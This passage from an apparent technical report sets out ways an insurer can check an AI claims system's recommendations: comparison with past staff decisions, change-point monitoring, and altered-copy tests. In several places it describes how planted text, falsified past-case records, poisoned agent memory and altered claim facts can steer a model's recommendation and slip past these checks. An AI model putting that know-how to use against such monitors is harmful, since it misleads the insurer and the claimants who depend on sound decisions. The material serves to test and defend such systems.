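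The model was a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates two groups, such as patients who received a drug and those who didn't. The researchers turned a patient's position relative to the boundary into a probability by estimating from the data how often patients at that position received the drug.

Many decisions were too hard to predict. The researchers kept a model only if it predicted doctors' actions with an AUROC of at least 0.68, and 39% of the models failed. The system couldn't raise alerts about errors in the decisions those models covered.

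The researchers wanted to avoid alerts about decisions that new information explained, so they scored each decision against the patient's condition beforehand and again against the condition a day later. They used the lower score as the alert score. If stopping a drug scored 0.9 against the patient's condition on Monday but 0.3 against the condition on Tuesday, after new test results, the alert score would be 0.3. An insurer could do the same when new documents arrive on a claim.

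Fifteen physicians then judged 222 alerts, with three of them looking at each one. An alert counted as true if at least two of the three found it useful. These are the shares of alerts that passed, with strong alerts being those that scored 0.8 or higher:

| Alert | All | Strong | Weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test not ordered | 67 of 101 (66%) | 51 of 70 (73%) | 16 of 31 (52%) |
| Medication continued | 32 of 66 (48%) | 10 of 19 (53%) | 22 of 47 (47%) |
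| Medication not ordered | 22 of 55 (40%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 17 of 45 (38%) |
| Total | 121 of 222 (55%) | 66 of 99 (67%) | 55 of 123 (45%) |

The share of true alerts rose from 25% in the lowest range of scores to about two-thirds in the highest. Part of the rise comes from the mix of alerts, because most of the strong ones were about missing laboratory tests, and physicians found alerts of that type useful more often anyway. But strong alerts also did better within each type, although the numbers for medication are small. Overall, the score separated useful alerts from the others with an AUROC of 0.64, well below what confidence scores achieve on ordinary errors in the better studies.

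One true alert was for a patient taking levothyroxine, a thyroid drug. The hospital had ordered a week's supply, but the patient stayed longer and nobody renewed the order. A false alert recommended continuing heparin, which prevents blood clots, for a patient who was back in surgery because of bleeding. The bleeding appeared only in the written progress notes, which the system couldn't read.

Missing information of this kind was one cause of false alerts. Others were drug interactions, tests that doctors order together as a panel, and less common treatments that served the same purpose. The system also had trouble with planned sequences, such as moving a patient from heparin to warfarin after a valve replacement. An insurer should expect similar false alerts when the reason for a decision is in phone call notes, or when staff have settled a claim in an unusual but acceptable way.

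The physicians judged whether an alert was useful, which isn't quite the same as whether the doctors had made an error. Usefulness was also a matter of opinion, and two physicians reviewing the same alert agreed on it 59% to 80% of the time, depending on the group. The alerts selected for review favoured high scores and patients with several alerts, so a working system might have a different share of true alerts. Because the physicians reviewed only alerts, the study couldn't measure the true-positive rate.

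### Intensive care and prescriptions

The Pittsburgh researchers then applied the method to 24,658 intensive-care admissions. In *Data-driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU*, Hauskrecht, Visweswaran and colleagues had 16 physicians judge 400 alerts about missing medications and tests. The physicians judged 52% of the alerts to be true, including 44% of those about medications and 66% of those about laboratory tests. In a later evaluation on the same number of admissions, 18 clinicians judged 240 alerts, and the overall share of true alerts ranged from 44% to 71%.

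To control the number of alerts, the researchers tied the limit for each action to how common that action was:

highest alert rate = 0.05 × how often doctors take the action

If doctors gave aspirin on 40% of patient-days, the system could raise an alert about missing aspirin on at most 2% of them. Hauskrecht and colleagues estimated that the strong models would together produce between 0.55 and 0.95 alerts per patient per day. A 20-bed unit would therefore get 11 to 19 alerts a day, about half of them true.

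Two other studies did measure how many unusual decisions a check found. *Evidence-based Anomaly Detection in Clinical Domains*, a 2007 study of hospital care for pneumonia, found 53% of the unusual decisions, with a precision of 50%. In a study by Hogue and colleagues, which *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* summarises, a model for spotting atypical medication orders found only 26% of them, with a precision of 35%. It did better on patients' whole medication profiles, finding 75% of the atypical ones with a precision of 49%.

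Results for commercial prescription-checking systems depend heavily on what counts as a true alert. MedAware's alerts cover problems such as unusual doses and drugs that don't fit the diagnosis. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that, at two medical centres in Boston, reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of its alerts clinically valid. On a hospital ward elsewhere, doctors changed the prescription in response to 43% of its alerts, according to *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*. The different setting may partly explain the lower figure, but a doctor can also agree that an alert is valid and still see no reason to act.

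Even an accepted alert may not mean the decision was wrong. The same evaluation tested MedGuard, another machine-learning system, on 438,596 prescriptions. MedGuard raised alerts on 2.28% of them, and doctors accepted 56.55% of its recommendations. Some of the resulting changes added a missing diagnosis to the record but left the prescription unchanged. An insurer that counts accepted flags should record separately whether the reviewer changed the decision or only the file.

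All these studies judged alerts that doctors could ignore, and most didn't compare what happened with and without the alerts. A randomised trial in the intensive-care units of two Pittsburgh hospitals aims to make that comparison. According to Veeva's *Real-time NOMA Evaluation*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, a clinician screens the alerts and contacts the treating team about those that seem relevant. Syfrah (2025), which also republishes the entry, gives a target of 3,000 patients and a planned end date of June 2027. The researchers expect to screen about 30 alerts per unit each day and pass on about 5. They will compare how often doctors take a given action when they see the alert with how often they take it when the alert is hidden. The comparison matters because doctors may correct many unusual decisions without prompting.

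### Comparing AI predictions with training examples

The hospital studies tested clinicians' decisions. An AI system may make different mistakes, such as misreading a scanned amount, so the shares of true alerts don't carry over to it. Machine-learning researchers have tested similar checks on classifiers' predictions, using the labelled training examples as the past cases.

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, proposed a trust score that uses distances instead of counting neighbours. It first discards isolated examples of each class, which are more likely to be mislabelled or untypical. Then

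trust score = distance to the nearest other class ÷ distance to the predicted class

Suppose the system recommends denying a claim. The nearest remaining approved claim is 0.3 away and the nearest denied one is 1.2 away, so the trust score is 0.3/1.2, or 0.25. A score below 1 means the claim is closer to cases with a different outcome from the one recommended. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues found that low trust scores identified wrong predictions with high precision and consistently did better than the classifier's confidence.

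Later results were less favourable. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared nine scores, including the trust score and ordinary softmax confidence, on six sets of medical images. None of the alternatives consistently beat softmax confidence by a significant margin. This result is more relevant to a hospital because the task was to find an AI system's wrong diagnoses.

Neighbours can still add information to the confidence score. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) trained a function to combine the labels of nearby examples with the classifier's own probabilities. This function detected errors better than the labels alone, the probabilities alone, or the trust score. An insurer with enough audited claims could fit a simple version, a logistic regression that uses the confidence and departure scores to predict whether a recommendation is wrong.

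The other well-known design from 2018 looks inside the model. A neural network processes an input in a series of layers, and each layer produces its own list of numbers. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, retrieved the nearest training examples at every layer and counted those whose label differed from a possible answer:

nonconformity of an answer = sum over layers of neighbours with a different label

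If a network has 4 layers and the method retrieves 20 neighbours at each, the total lies between 0 and 80. The method compares each possible answer's total with those of held-out calibration cases to get a p-value, much like the one above, and predicts the answer with the highest p-value. That p-value is the prediction's credibility. Low credibility means the training examples don't support even the best answer.

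Papernot and McDaniel found that credibility was below 10% on images that they had geometrically transformed or that belonged to none of the classes in the training data, while the ordinary network's confidence was between 20% and 50%. Credibility was also low on inputs altered by existing attacks, where confidence often fails.

Attacks designed for this method can be more effective. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) found that small changes to an image could fool it. However, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) tested attacks on handwritten digits and found that images which fooled the model had low credibility unless the change was large enough for a person to see. Credibility may therefore expose some successful attacks, though a better attack could overturn that result.

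Deep k-nearest neighbours needs access to the model's internal layers and its training examples, which a customer using a hosted model usually doesn't have. Its similarity measure also comes from the model, so someone who tampers with the model may change which examples count as similar. A similarity measure based on the insurer's own records avoids both problems.

### Testing the check on the insurer's own system

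None of these results shows how well comparing insurance claims with past staff decisions would catch an AI system's mistakes. The hospital studies tested people's decisions, and the classifier studies used training labels on benchmark data. The insurer can find out by running the past-case check on the 1,000 claims that its staff decided a second time, after removing those claims from the reference cases.

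The 700 claims with a confidence score of 0.99 are the most useful group to examine, because the confidence check would accept them all, including 16 errors. Suppose the past-case check flags 8 of these errors and 17 of the 684 sound recommendations. About a third of its flags would then be right, compared with 2.3% if the insurer reviewed claims from this group at random. But with only 16 errors, the true-positive rate of 50% is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Auditing more high-confidence claims would narrow this range.

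To test the check against manipulation, the insurer has to create its own cases. It can take claims that staff denied, plant text in them that makes the system recommend approval, and count how many the check flags. It should repeat the test after changing the facts used to measure distance, such as the amount or the type of damage, because those changes also affect which past claims the check retrieves.

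## When past cases mislead the check

The past-case check uses earlier staff decisions as a separate opinion on the new claim. That opinion is of little use if the AI system has read the same records, if staff decided the earlier claims wrongly or under old rules, or if the earlier claims only seem similar.

### When the AI system reads the same records

Many AI systems retrieve similar past cases and show them to the model along with the written policy. If the insurer's check uses the same records, the recommendation and the check can both be wrong for the same reason.

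Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, measured how strongly records of past cases affect a model's decisions. They paraphrased nine public policies, including Airbnb's refund policy and Apple's warranty, and wrote requests under each. They kept 65 requests that the model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sometimes approved and sometimes denied. For each request, they wrote six near-copies with a few facts changed, three that deserved approval under the policy and three that deserved denial. The model then decided the original request after being shown one of these groups of three, and the researchers varied the decisions recorded for the cases in the group.

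One request came from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after about ten minutes. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved it in 3 of 6 runs. The researchers then added three weaker complaints as past cases, such as a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side. DeepSeek approved the request in 0 of 6 runs when those complaints were marked "deny", and in 6 of 6 when they were marked "approve".

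These are DeepSeek's approval rates across all 65 requests. Without past cases, the rate was 51.5%.

| Recorded decision on the past cases | Their facts call for approval | Their facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| Deny | 6.4% | 32.1% |

Switching the recorded decisions in past cases from deny to approve raised the approval rate by an average of 39.1 percentage points, with increases under all nine policies. But when DeepSeek saw only the facts of the past cases, without the decisions, it approved fewer requests next to strong cases than next to weak ones. A strong case may make the current request seem less serious. For example, having only ten minutes of hot water may seem a minor problem compared with having no water at all.

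Yao and colleagues repeated the test on six other models. Each cell below gives two changes in the approval rate, in percentage points. The first comes from the original near-copies and the second from a set that changed only the facts relevant to the rule in doubt.

| Model | Records say approve instead of deny | Strong past cases instead of weak ones, no decisions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 / +31.3 | −22.1 / −13.3 |
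| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 / +23.1 | −27.2 / −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 / −3.6 | −19.0 / −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 / +36.4 | −19.5 / −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 / +2.3 | −12.8 / −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 / −7.9 | −27.2 / −41.0 |

Haiku, Sonnet and Luna followed the recorded decisions. Opus, Terra and Sol showed no detectable positive effect, though opposite shifts on individual requests can average out to near zero. All six models moved against the facts, so hiding the recorded decisions wouldn't make past cases neutral. All the requests were close calls for DeepSeek, and results may differ for clear-cut claims.

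In a more realistic test, a keyword search picked three cases from a store of 780. Flipping every recorded decision in the store moved DeepSeek's approval rate 24.9 points towards the false records. Most of the cases it retrieved were near-copies of the request, which a real store would seldom contain. When the researchers removed each request's near-copies, the shift was still 15.6 points. They detected no such shift in Opus or Sol.

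Warning the model only partly reduced the effect of the recorded decisions. In a separate run, that effect on DeepSeek was 39.0 points without a warning, 21.8 with a warning that past decisions might be wrong and an instruction to decide by the written criteria, and 29.1 with an instruction not to rely on past decisions at all.

Suppose staff denied 19 of the 20 claims most similar to a new one. The estimated chance of approval is then 9.1%, so the insurer's check flags a recommendation to approve. If an attacker adds false records so that 15 of the 20 most similar claims are approvals, the estimate rises to (15 + 1) ÷ (20 + 2), or 73%, and the check no longer flags the recommendation. The same false records may have led the model to recommend approval. When the model and the check both rely on corrupted records, their agreement is not evidence that the recommendation is sound.

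Studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks and store notes for later use, suggest that a large store gives limited protection against planted notes. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), planted notes that an agent retrieved for a related task affected its behaviour in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. In *MemPoison* (2026), adding clean records diluted the planted ones, but the corruption rate was still 39% to 44% with 500 records in the store. A different search method reduced it to about 21%.

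A store of past cases can also become unreliable without an attacker if the AI system's own output is added to it. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that answered questions about hospital records using GPT-4o mini, an older model. With a fixed store of 100 examples, the agent was right 16.9% of the time. When it also stored every answer it gave, accuracy fell to 13.0%, because it tended to copy its earlier answers to similar questions, including the wrong ones. Storing only the correct answers raised accuracy to 38.9%. A driving agent showed the same pattern, but results for an agent that classified network attacks changed little.

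Deleting a bad record may not undo its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can act on a faulty rule and later infer the same rule again from the record of its actions. An insurer that finds a false record should therefore recheck the decisions made while the system was using it.

The main remedy is a reference store that the AI system cannot read or write to. If the system needs past cases, it can have a separate set. The insurer should also exclude from the store any decisions that staff made after seeing the recommendation, since some of these will repeat it. To get fresh cases, staff could decide a random 1% of the 10,000 daily claims without seeing any AI output, which would add about 36,500 decisions a year.

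### When past decisions were wrong

A store of past cases can contain mistakes even if nobody has tampered with it. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined 250 refusals to authorise care and 250 refusals to pay. All were issued in one week of June 2019 by 15 large private insurers that run Medicare plans. The report estimated that 13% of the refusals to authorise care and 18% of the refusals to pay concerned requests that met the rules. Some insurers had applied criteria that Medicare's rules don't contain, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Most of the wrong refusals to pay came from staff errors, such as overlooking a document, or from faults in the processing software.

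Scattered mistakes in past cases do limited harm to the check. If staff should have approved all 20 similar claims but wrongly denied 3, the estimated chance that a new claim should be approved is still 82%. A wrong criterion does more harm because it affects the same kind of claim every time. If staff wrongly denied 19 of 20 scans for lack of an X-ray, the check flags a correct approval and accepts another wrong denial.

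Appeals correct only some of these records. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. Out of every 100 denials, about 17 became approvals and 82 stayed on record because no one appealed. The error rate among those 82 is unknown, since people may appeal mainly when they have a strong case.

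In the same data, insurers denied 40% of requests from nursing home residents and 11% of requests from everyone else. The gap could reflect bias, but it might also reflect real differences in need, and HHS OIG asked for an investigation of the reasons. A past-case check that matches on where the patient lives would treat the higher denial rate as normal, whatever the reason for it.

A successful appeal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong. Insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage in 2025, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% in the Affordable Care Act marketplace, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) by KFF, a US health-policy research organisation. Some of the original requests may have lacked a required document. If the insurer changes such a record from "deny" to "approve",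 it should also add the missing document to the facts. Otherwise the store will contain an approved claim without the document needed to support it.

If reviewers keep upholding flagged recommendations of the same type, the past decisions that conflict with those recommendations may be wrong. The insurer can then audit the neighbours whose outcomes differed from the recommendation. In the scan example, a senior reviewer could decide 5 of the 19 denied requests again without seeing the recorded outcome. If most of the 5 deserved approval, the other 14 need checking too. The insurer should also audit some neighbours whose outcomes matched the recommendation, because the AI system and past staff may have made the same mistake.

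Automatic cleaning is riskier. Yao and colleagues note that researchers have long used methods that remove stored cases whose neighbours disagree with them. In the scan example, such a method would delete the one correct approval and keep the 19 wrong denials.

### When rules or claims change

A change in the rules makes correct recommendations look unusual. Suppose the insurer starts covering flooded basements on 1 March and updates the AI system the same day. The system now recommends approving basement claims, but staff denied nearly all the earlier ones, so the check repeatedly flags correct approvals. A broader change, such as a higher minimum claim on every policy, would cause flags across all types of claim at once.

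The data can shift even when the rules stay the same. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services used to predict which patients were likely to need hospital care. In March 2023, a new test kit began to shift the results of one blood test, and Clalit's monitoring detected the shift in mid-2023. The test had little influence on this model's predictions, but a past-case check that relied on the test could have matched patients tested with the new kit to the wrong past patients.

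Change-point monitoring can detect such a change and estimate when it began. Liu, Wright and Hauskrecht, in *Change-Point Detection Method for Clinical Decision Support System Rule Monitoring*, developed a version for hospital software that raises alerts according to fixed rules. An insurer could apply the same steps to its daily flags:

1. Count the flags each day and replace each count *x* with √(*x* + 0.5), so that high counts don't vary much more than low ones.
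2. Estimate the weekly pattern from the last 140 days and subtract it, so that a quiet weekend doesn't look like a change.
3. Take the last 14 days. For each possible starting day, measure how much better the counts fit two averages, one before that day and one from that day on, than a single average.
4. Keep the day with the largest improvement as the suspected date, and raise an alarm if the improvement exceeds a chosen limit.

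The measure of improvement is a log-likelihood ratio:

score = largest value over *c* of [log *L*(two averages, change on day *c*) − log *L*(one average)]

Here *L* is the likelihood of the counts under the best-fitting model. Suppose the insurer has about 250 flags a day for nine days and then about 400 a day for five. Two averages with a change on day 10 would fit both periods, unlike a single average of 304. After an alarm on day 14, the insurer could therefore trace the increase to day 10 and look up what it changed that day.

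Liu and colleagues tested their method on 14 hospital rules with 22 known changes. At almost any given rate of false alarms, it detected the changes sooner than the three existing methods they tested. Small changes were much harder to detect. When the researchers artificially raised the counts by 20%, the method did only slightly better than random scores. The insurer should therefore count flags separately for each type of claim. If basement flags rise from 2 a day to 20, the total rises from 250 to 268, which is easy to miss, but the basement count rises tenfold.

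Repeated testing also produces false alarms. An insurer that tests for a change every day at the usual 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) proposes a calibration monitor that limits these. It keeps a running total of evidence, which tends to grow only after a change, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 20. If nothing changes, the chance of an alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. After an alarm, a separate calculation estimates when the change began. On synthetic data, the monitor's detection rates were competitive with the best alternatives, but it took much longer to detect changes that affected only some inputs.

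*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using cumulative-sum charts to detect slow changes in how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on audited cases. These charts add up small departures from the expected level. Ten extra flags a day are hardly noticeable, but they total 300 after a month. Liu and colleagues point out that these charts usually need a fixed reference level, which is a problem if the normal level drifts.

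It also helps to know what changed. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) reports on UCSF, a hospital system that used AI to draft clinical notes. Suppliers often updated the product without notice. One monitor listed the kinds of edit that had become more or less common, such as removing irrelevant content, and the hospital's AI team found this more useful than an alarm alone.

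Each stored decision should include the version of the rule that staff applied, which prevents many of the false flags. After 1 March, the check can then ignore old basement denials but still use old claims for cracked phones. The insurer needs new basement decisions before the check can work on basement claims. If it calculates p-values separately for these claims and flags those of 0.025 or less, it needs at least 39 calibration cases, because the smallest possible p-value with 39 cases is 1 ÷ 40, or 0.025.

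Sorting changes by cause can also reduce needless alerts. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that separates new versions of medical code lists from coding changes that AI may have caused. But the sorting can be wrong, and a team that trusts it too much may dismiss an important alert.

### When there are no close neighbours

A rare claim can get a reassuring result from irrelevant cases. If the past cases include no claims for stolen harps, the 20 nearest might be claims for stolen televisions and guitars, of which staff approved 19. The check then gives an approval a 91% chance, although a harp may need proof of value that a television doesn't.

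A maximum distance keeps the check from relying on past cases that are too different, because it returns "cannot judge" when too few cases fall within that distance. Low agreement among past cases isn't a reliable substitute for measuring distance, because distant cases can agree by chance or because staff approve most claims.

The insurer can set this minimum-similarity rule by testing how well neighbours predict held-out staff decisions at different distances. Suppose the prediction is right 94% of the time when the twentieth-nearest neighbour is within a distance of 1, 88% when it is between 1 and 2, and 81% when it is beyond 2. If staff approve 80% of all claims, always guessing "approve" would be almost as accurate as predicting from neighbours when the twentieth is beyond 2, so 2 is a sensible limit.

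The test cases should be separate from the reference cases. Otherwise, each test case is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero, and ordinary new claims seem unusually far away by comparison. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) gives an example of this kind of mistake. A detector of unusual images seemed to catch every image designed to evade it, but its threshold came from the data used to build it. On new data, it also flagged 77% of ordinary images.

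The insurer should track how many claims of each type get "cannot judge". If 15% of commercial claims get that result, a low number of flags for that group is partly due to claims the check never assessed. Staff need to review those claims another way, and their decisions can fill the gap in the store.

### When altered facts change the neighbours

Manipulating a claim's facts can change both the recommendation and the similar past cases used to check it. Suppose a pipe leaked slowly for a year, which the policy doesn't cover, and the claimant reports a sudden burst. Staff denied 19 of the 20 claims most similar to the real one, so the check would estimate a 9.1% chance of approval and flag a recommendation to approve. But staff approved 19 of the 20 claims most similar to the reported burst, so the estimate rises to 91% and the check, working correctly on false information, doesn't flag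 the approval.

Using the insurer's own records protects the check against text planted in an invoice, but those records may not show how the pipe broke.

Experiments on images show that an attacker can move an input towards false neighbours. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, changing each pixel of a handwritten digit by at most a fifth of its range cut the classifier's accuracy from 98.8% to 17.4%. The attacker had full access to the model and its examples. In *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, attackers had to make visible changes to the images. A manipulated claim would be harder to spot, because changing "slow leak" to "burst" alters only one field and leaves nothing that looks odd.

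A minimum-similarity rule won't help here, because the altered claim looks like many ordinary ones. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* found that even in image tests, distance-based detectors caught none of the inputs designed to evade them once the thresholds were set properly.

The insurer has to verify the facts that determine the neighbours. It can find out which ones matter by running the search twice, once with all the facts and once with only those it can confirm independently, such as the policy terms, past claims and the weather on the day. In the leak example, staff might have approved 9 of the 20 neighbours found using only the confirmed facts, compared with 19 of 20 once the reported burst is included. The approval then depends heavily on the claimant's word, and a plumber's inspection could establish whether the pipe burst. Many honest claims will show the same gap, so the insurer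 might reserve inspections for expensive claims and a small random sample of the rest.

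## Running the same case again in altered form

Sometimes an insurer has reason to doubt a confidence score but has no similar past cases to compare. Suppose the system recommends approving a claim for a stolen harp with a score of 0.97, and the past-case check returns "cannot judge". The insurer can then use an altered-copy check, changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the facts, and running the claim again. If the recommendation changes, the check flags it.

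Running a case again with irrelevant details changed doesn't require knowing the correct answer or having access to the model's internals. If the recommendation changes, this shows that the original depended on something irrelevant. Getting the same recommendation is weaker evidence that it is sound, because a model that misreads the policy will probably misread it in every version of the case.

Running the identical request again reveals less than altering it. Ding (2026) found in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* that GPT-4.1, an older model, often gave the same answer in at least 80% of its runs on graduate-level science questions, but 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that reordering the options turned many more of Jev's right answers into wrong ones than repeating the request did.

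### Why copies add little on ordinary cases

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested whether altered copies help detect errors that confidence alone does not reveal. They made six copies of each image: one rotated by 2 degrees, one with brightness raised by 10%, one with contrast raised by 10%, one with faint noise, one with a slight blur and one with JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages two numbers: the share of copies that kept the original label, and 1 minus the average change in confidence. If 5 of 6 copies kept the label and confidence moved by 0.04 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.96) ÷ 2, or about 0.90.

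On ordinary images, the consistency score was worse than confidence at finding errors. The main test used "frozen" networks, in which only the final layer learns the new task. The AUROC was 0.819 for consistency and 0.876 for confidence, and the copies took 8 to 15 times as much computing. For networks trained fully on the task, the gap was 0.016 instead of 0.057. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.90, where an insurer would most want help, label changes were no better than guessing at finding errors.

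An inequality explains why. Before softmax, a network has a raw output for each option. The margin here is the gap between the two highest raw outputs. Altering the input shifts these outputs, and the size of the shift is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The recommendation can change only if

margin ≤ √2 × shift

With two options, a confidence of 0.55 corresponds to a margin of 0.2 between the two outputs, so a shift of 0.14 can be enough to reverse the recommendation. At a confidence of 0.99, the margin is 4.6 and a reversal takes a shift of at least 3.25. The smallest shift that closes a margin lowers the winning output and raises the other by the same amount. To close a margin of 4.6, each output has to move by 2.3, which gives a shift of √(2.3² + 2.3²), or 3.25.

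The original probabilities already contain the margin, so altered copies can add information only if wrong recommendations shift by different amounts from right ones with the same margin. Among ordinary images with similar margins, the size of the shift barely distinguished wrong recommendations from right ones (AUROC 0.515, where 0.5 is chance). The copies mostly changed the labels of low-confidence images, which a confidence threshold would have flagged anyway.

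Rows of data, which are closer to insurance claims, gave similar results. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, rewrote rows as lists, sentences or tables and changed the order of the columns. Depending on the model, 32% to 43% of the classifications changed under at least one rewrite. At that rate, the insurer would flag more than 3,000 of its 10,000 daily claims. Most of the changes were in borderline cases, where classifications were right about as often as wrong. Of the quarter of classifications each typed decision model was most confident about, only 0.9% to 3.1% changed.

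The inequality can also let the insurer run fewer altered copies. Kalita and Singh measured the largest shifts on a calibration set of 1,000 images, without needing the correct labels. They then set a margin threshold so that at most 5% of new images would both exceed it and change label in any copy. About 23% of images passed, and 98.9% of those were classified correctly, compared with 82.6% of the rest. Like the conformal threshold on confidence, the 5% limit doesn't hold against an attacker.

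### When something has inflated the confidence score

A consistency score computed from altered copies of each image detected attacks much better than confidence did. Kalita and Singh changed each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 brightness levels to make a network choose the wrong class. Confidence separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of only 0.37, because the attacked images usually had higher confidence, while the consistency score reached 0.83. When the attack could change pixels by up to 8 levels, the AUROC was 0.02 for confidence and 0.73 for the consistency score.

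The inequality still holds, but the size of the shift now helps distinguish attacked images from ordinary ones. The attack uses a precise pattern of pixel changes to create a large margin for the wrong class. Blurring or compressing the image partly removes that pattern, so the raw outputs can shift a lot. An ordinary image and an attacked one might both have a margin of 4.6, but blurring might shift the first by 0.5 and the second by 5. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it by making the wrong answer stable under these changes, but doing so reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 6% in Kalita and Singh's test.

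Accidental noise can inflate confidence in a similar way. On noisy photographs, the consistency score had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher than the margin's. Using only a blurred copy worked even better, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin, because blurring removes some of the noise. On already blurred photographs, the consistency score's AUROC was about 0.04 lower than the margin's.

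Kalita and Singh found that combining consistency with confidence helped only when they had labelled examples of similar noise. When they fitted the combination on clean images, the gain on noisy ones was 0.009. An insurer whose scanner produces speckled invoices should therefore set up the check using speckled invoices with known answers.

A model sometimes gives the same wrong answer on every altered copy of a case. In tests on retinal scans, one network recognised only 12% of the scans showing drusen, small deposits under the retina, which were rare in its training data. Its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as its other answers. A claims model trained on few examples of harps may likewise make the same mistake on every version of the harp claim.

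### When the name of an option misleads the model

In a typed decision model, each option has a name and a definition. An insurer might name an option "hold" and define it as "theft claims over £5,000 with no police report". The definition is the rule, but the model may choose based on the name instead.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, tested this on open models that work like Jev. In 833 text-classification cases, they gave each class another class's name but kept its definition correct. The accuracy of one model, LAYA-TD, fell from 0.85 to 0.14, while its average confidence fell only from 0.40 to 0.34. The AUROC of its confidence for separating right answers from wrong ones fell from 0.81 to 0.24. This means wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than right ones, so a confidence threshold would tend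 to accept wrong answers and send right ones to review.

The cause was that LAYA's software puts the name in front of the definition in the request, so the model reads both. Another open model, VON, reads only the definition, and the wrong names had no effect on it. LAYA's accuracy no longer depended on the names once Azizi and colleagues removed them from its input. When they added the names to VON's input, wrong names cut its accuracy from 0.85 to 0.23.

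They did not test Jev, whose code is private, but the earlier swap of "yes" and "no" showed that its decisions depend on option names. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun and Shi, 2026) compared those names with the neutral names "0" and "1" on Jev and two open models. Swapping the names changed decisions up to 70.4 percentage points more often with "yes" and "no" than with the neutral names.

An insurer is unlikely to name an option after its opposite, but even sensible names can cause errors. In a separate test, Azizi and colleagues had LAYA-TD route 3,500 artificial support tickets to "escalate" or "hold", with the rule stated only in the definitions. It was right on 74.2% of the tickets. They then renamed the options "A" and "B", ran every ticket again and flagged those where the decision changed. These counts follow from the published rates:

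| | Wrong | Right | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 597 | 68 | 665 |
| Not flagged | 306 | 2,529 | 2,835 |
| All | 903 | 2,597 | 3,500 |

The check flagged 19% of the tickets, with a precision of 90%, and caught 66% of the errors. With two options, one of the two versions must be right whenever they disagree. So the precision is simply how often the altered version is the right one:

precision = ½ + (accuracy gained by the alteration) ÷ (2 × share flagged)

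Neutral names raised accuracy by 15.1 points to 89.3%, so by the formula, the share of flags that were right is 0.5 + 0.151 ÷ 0.38, or 90%. If neutral names had not improved accuracy, the share would have been only 50%.

An insurer that finds a better version should therefore usually just use it. With neutral names, LAYA-TD was right on 89.3% of all the tickets, about the same as its accuracy on the unflagged tickets in the check, and nobody had to review anything. The check is for tasks where names need to keep their meaning. In the text-classification cases, for example, neutral names lowered LAYA-TD's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.80.

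Results also vary between models. The check flagged 20% of the tickets handled by Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary language model, and caught 76% of its errors with a precision of 80%. It flagged none of VON's tickets, although VON was wrong on 15% of them. The lack of flags meant only that names weren't causing VON's errors.

### Choosing what to alter

The best alteration removes a suspected cause of error. For example, blurring removes noise, and neutral names remove a misleading cue. Changes picked at random mostly disturb borderline cases, and making the changes stronger doesn't help. When Kalita and Singh strengthened all six image changes, the AUROC for finding errors fell from 0.903 to 0.755.

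Reversing the options is worth trying on any model that reads them in a list, because it can expose a sensitivity to their order that repeating the request or setting a confidence threshold would miss. GPT-6 Luna in OpenAI's Decisions API gave the same answer every time Zhang and colleagues re-sent an identical request. But reversing the options changed 23% of its row classifications overall and 14% of those with a probability of at least 0.8. Nearly all the changes favoured whichever option was now listed first.

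The insurer could look for planted text by running a claim with and without the claimant's letter. In the arithmetic tests on simulated web pages, a false comment usually lowered the probability of the right answer, and comparing the two runs would reveal such a drop. But removing an honest letter also removes evidence, which may rightly change the recommendation. If the comparison raises a flag, the reviewer should therefore verify the letter's claims.

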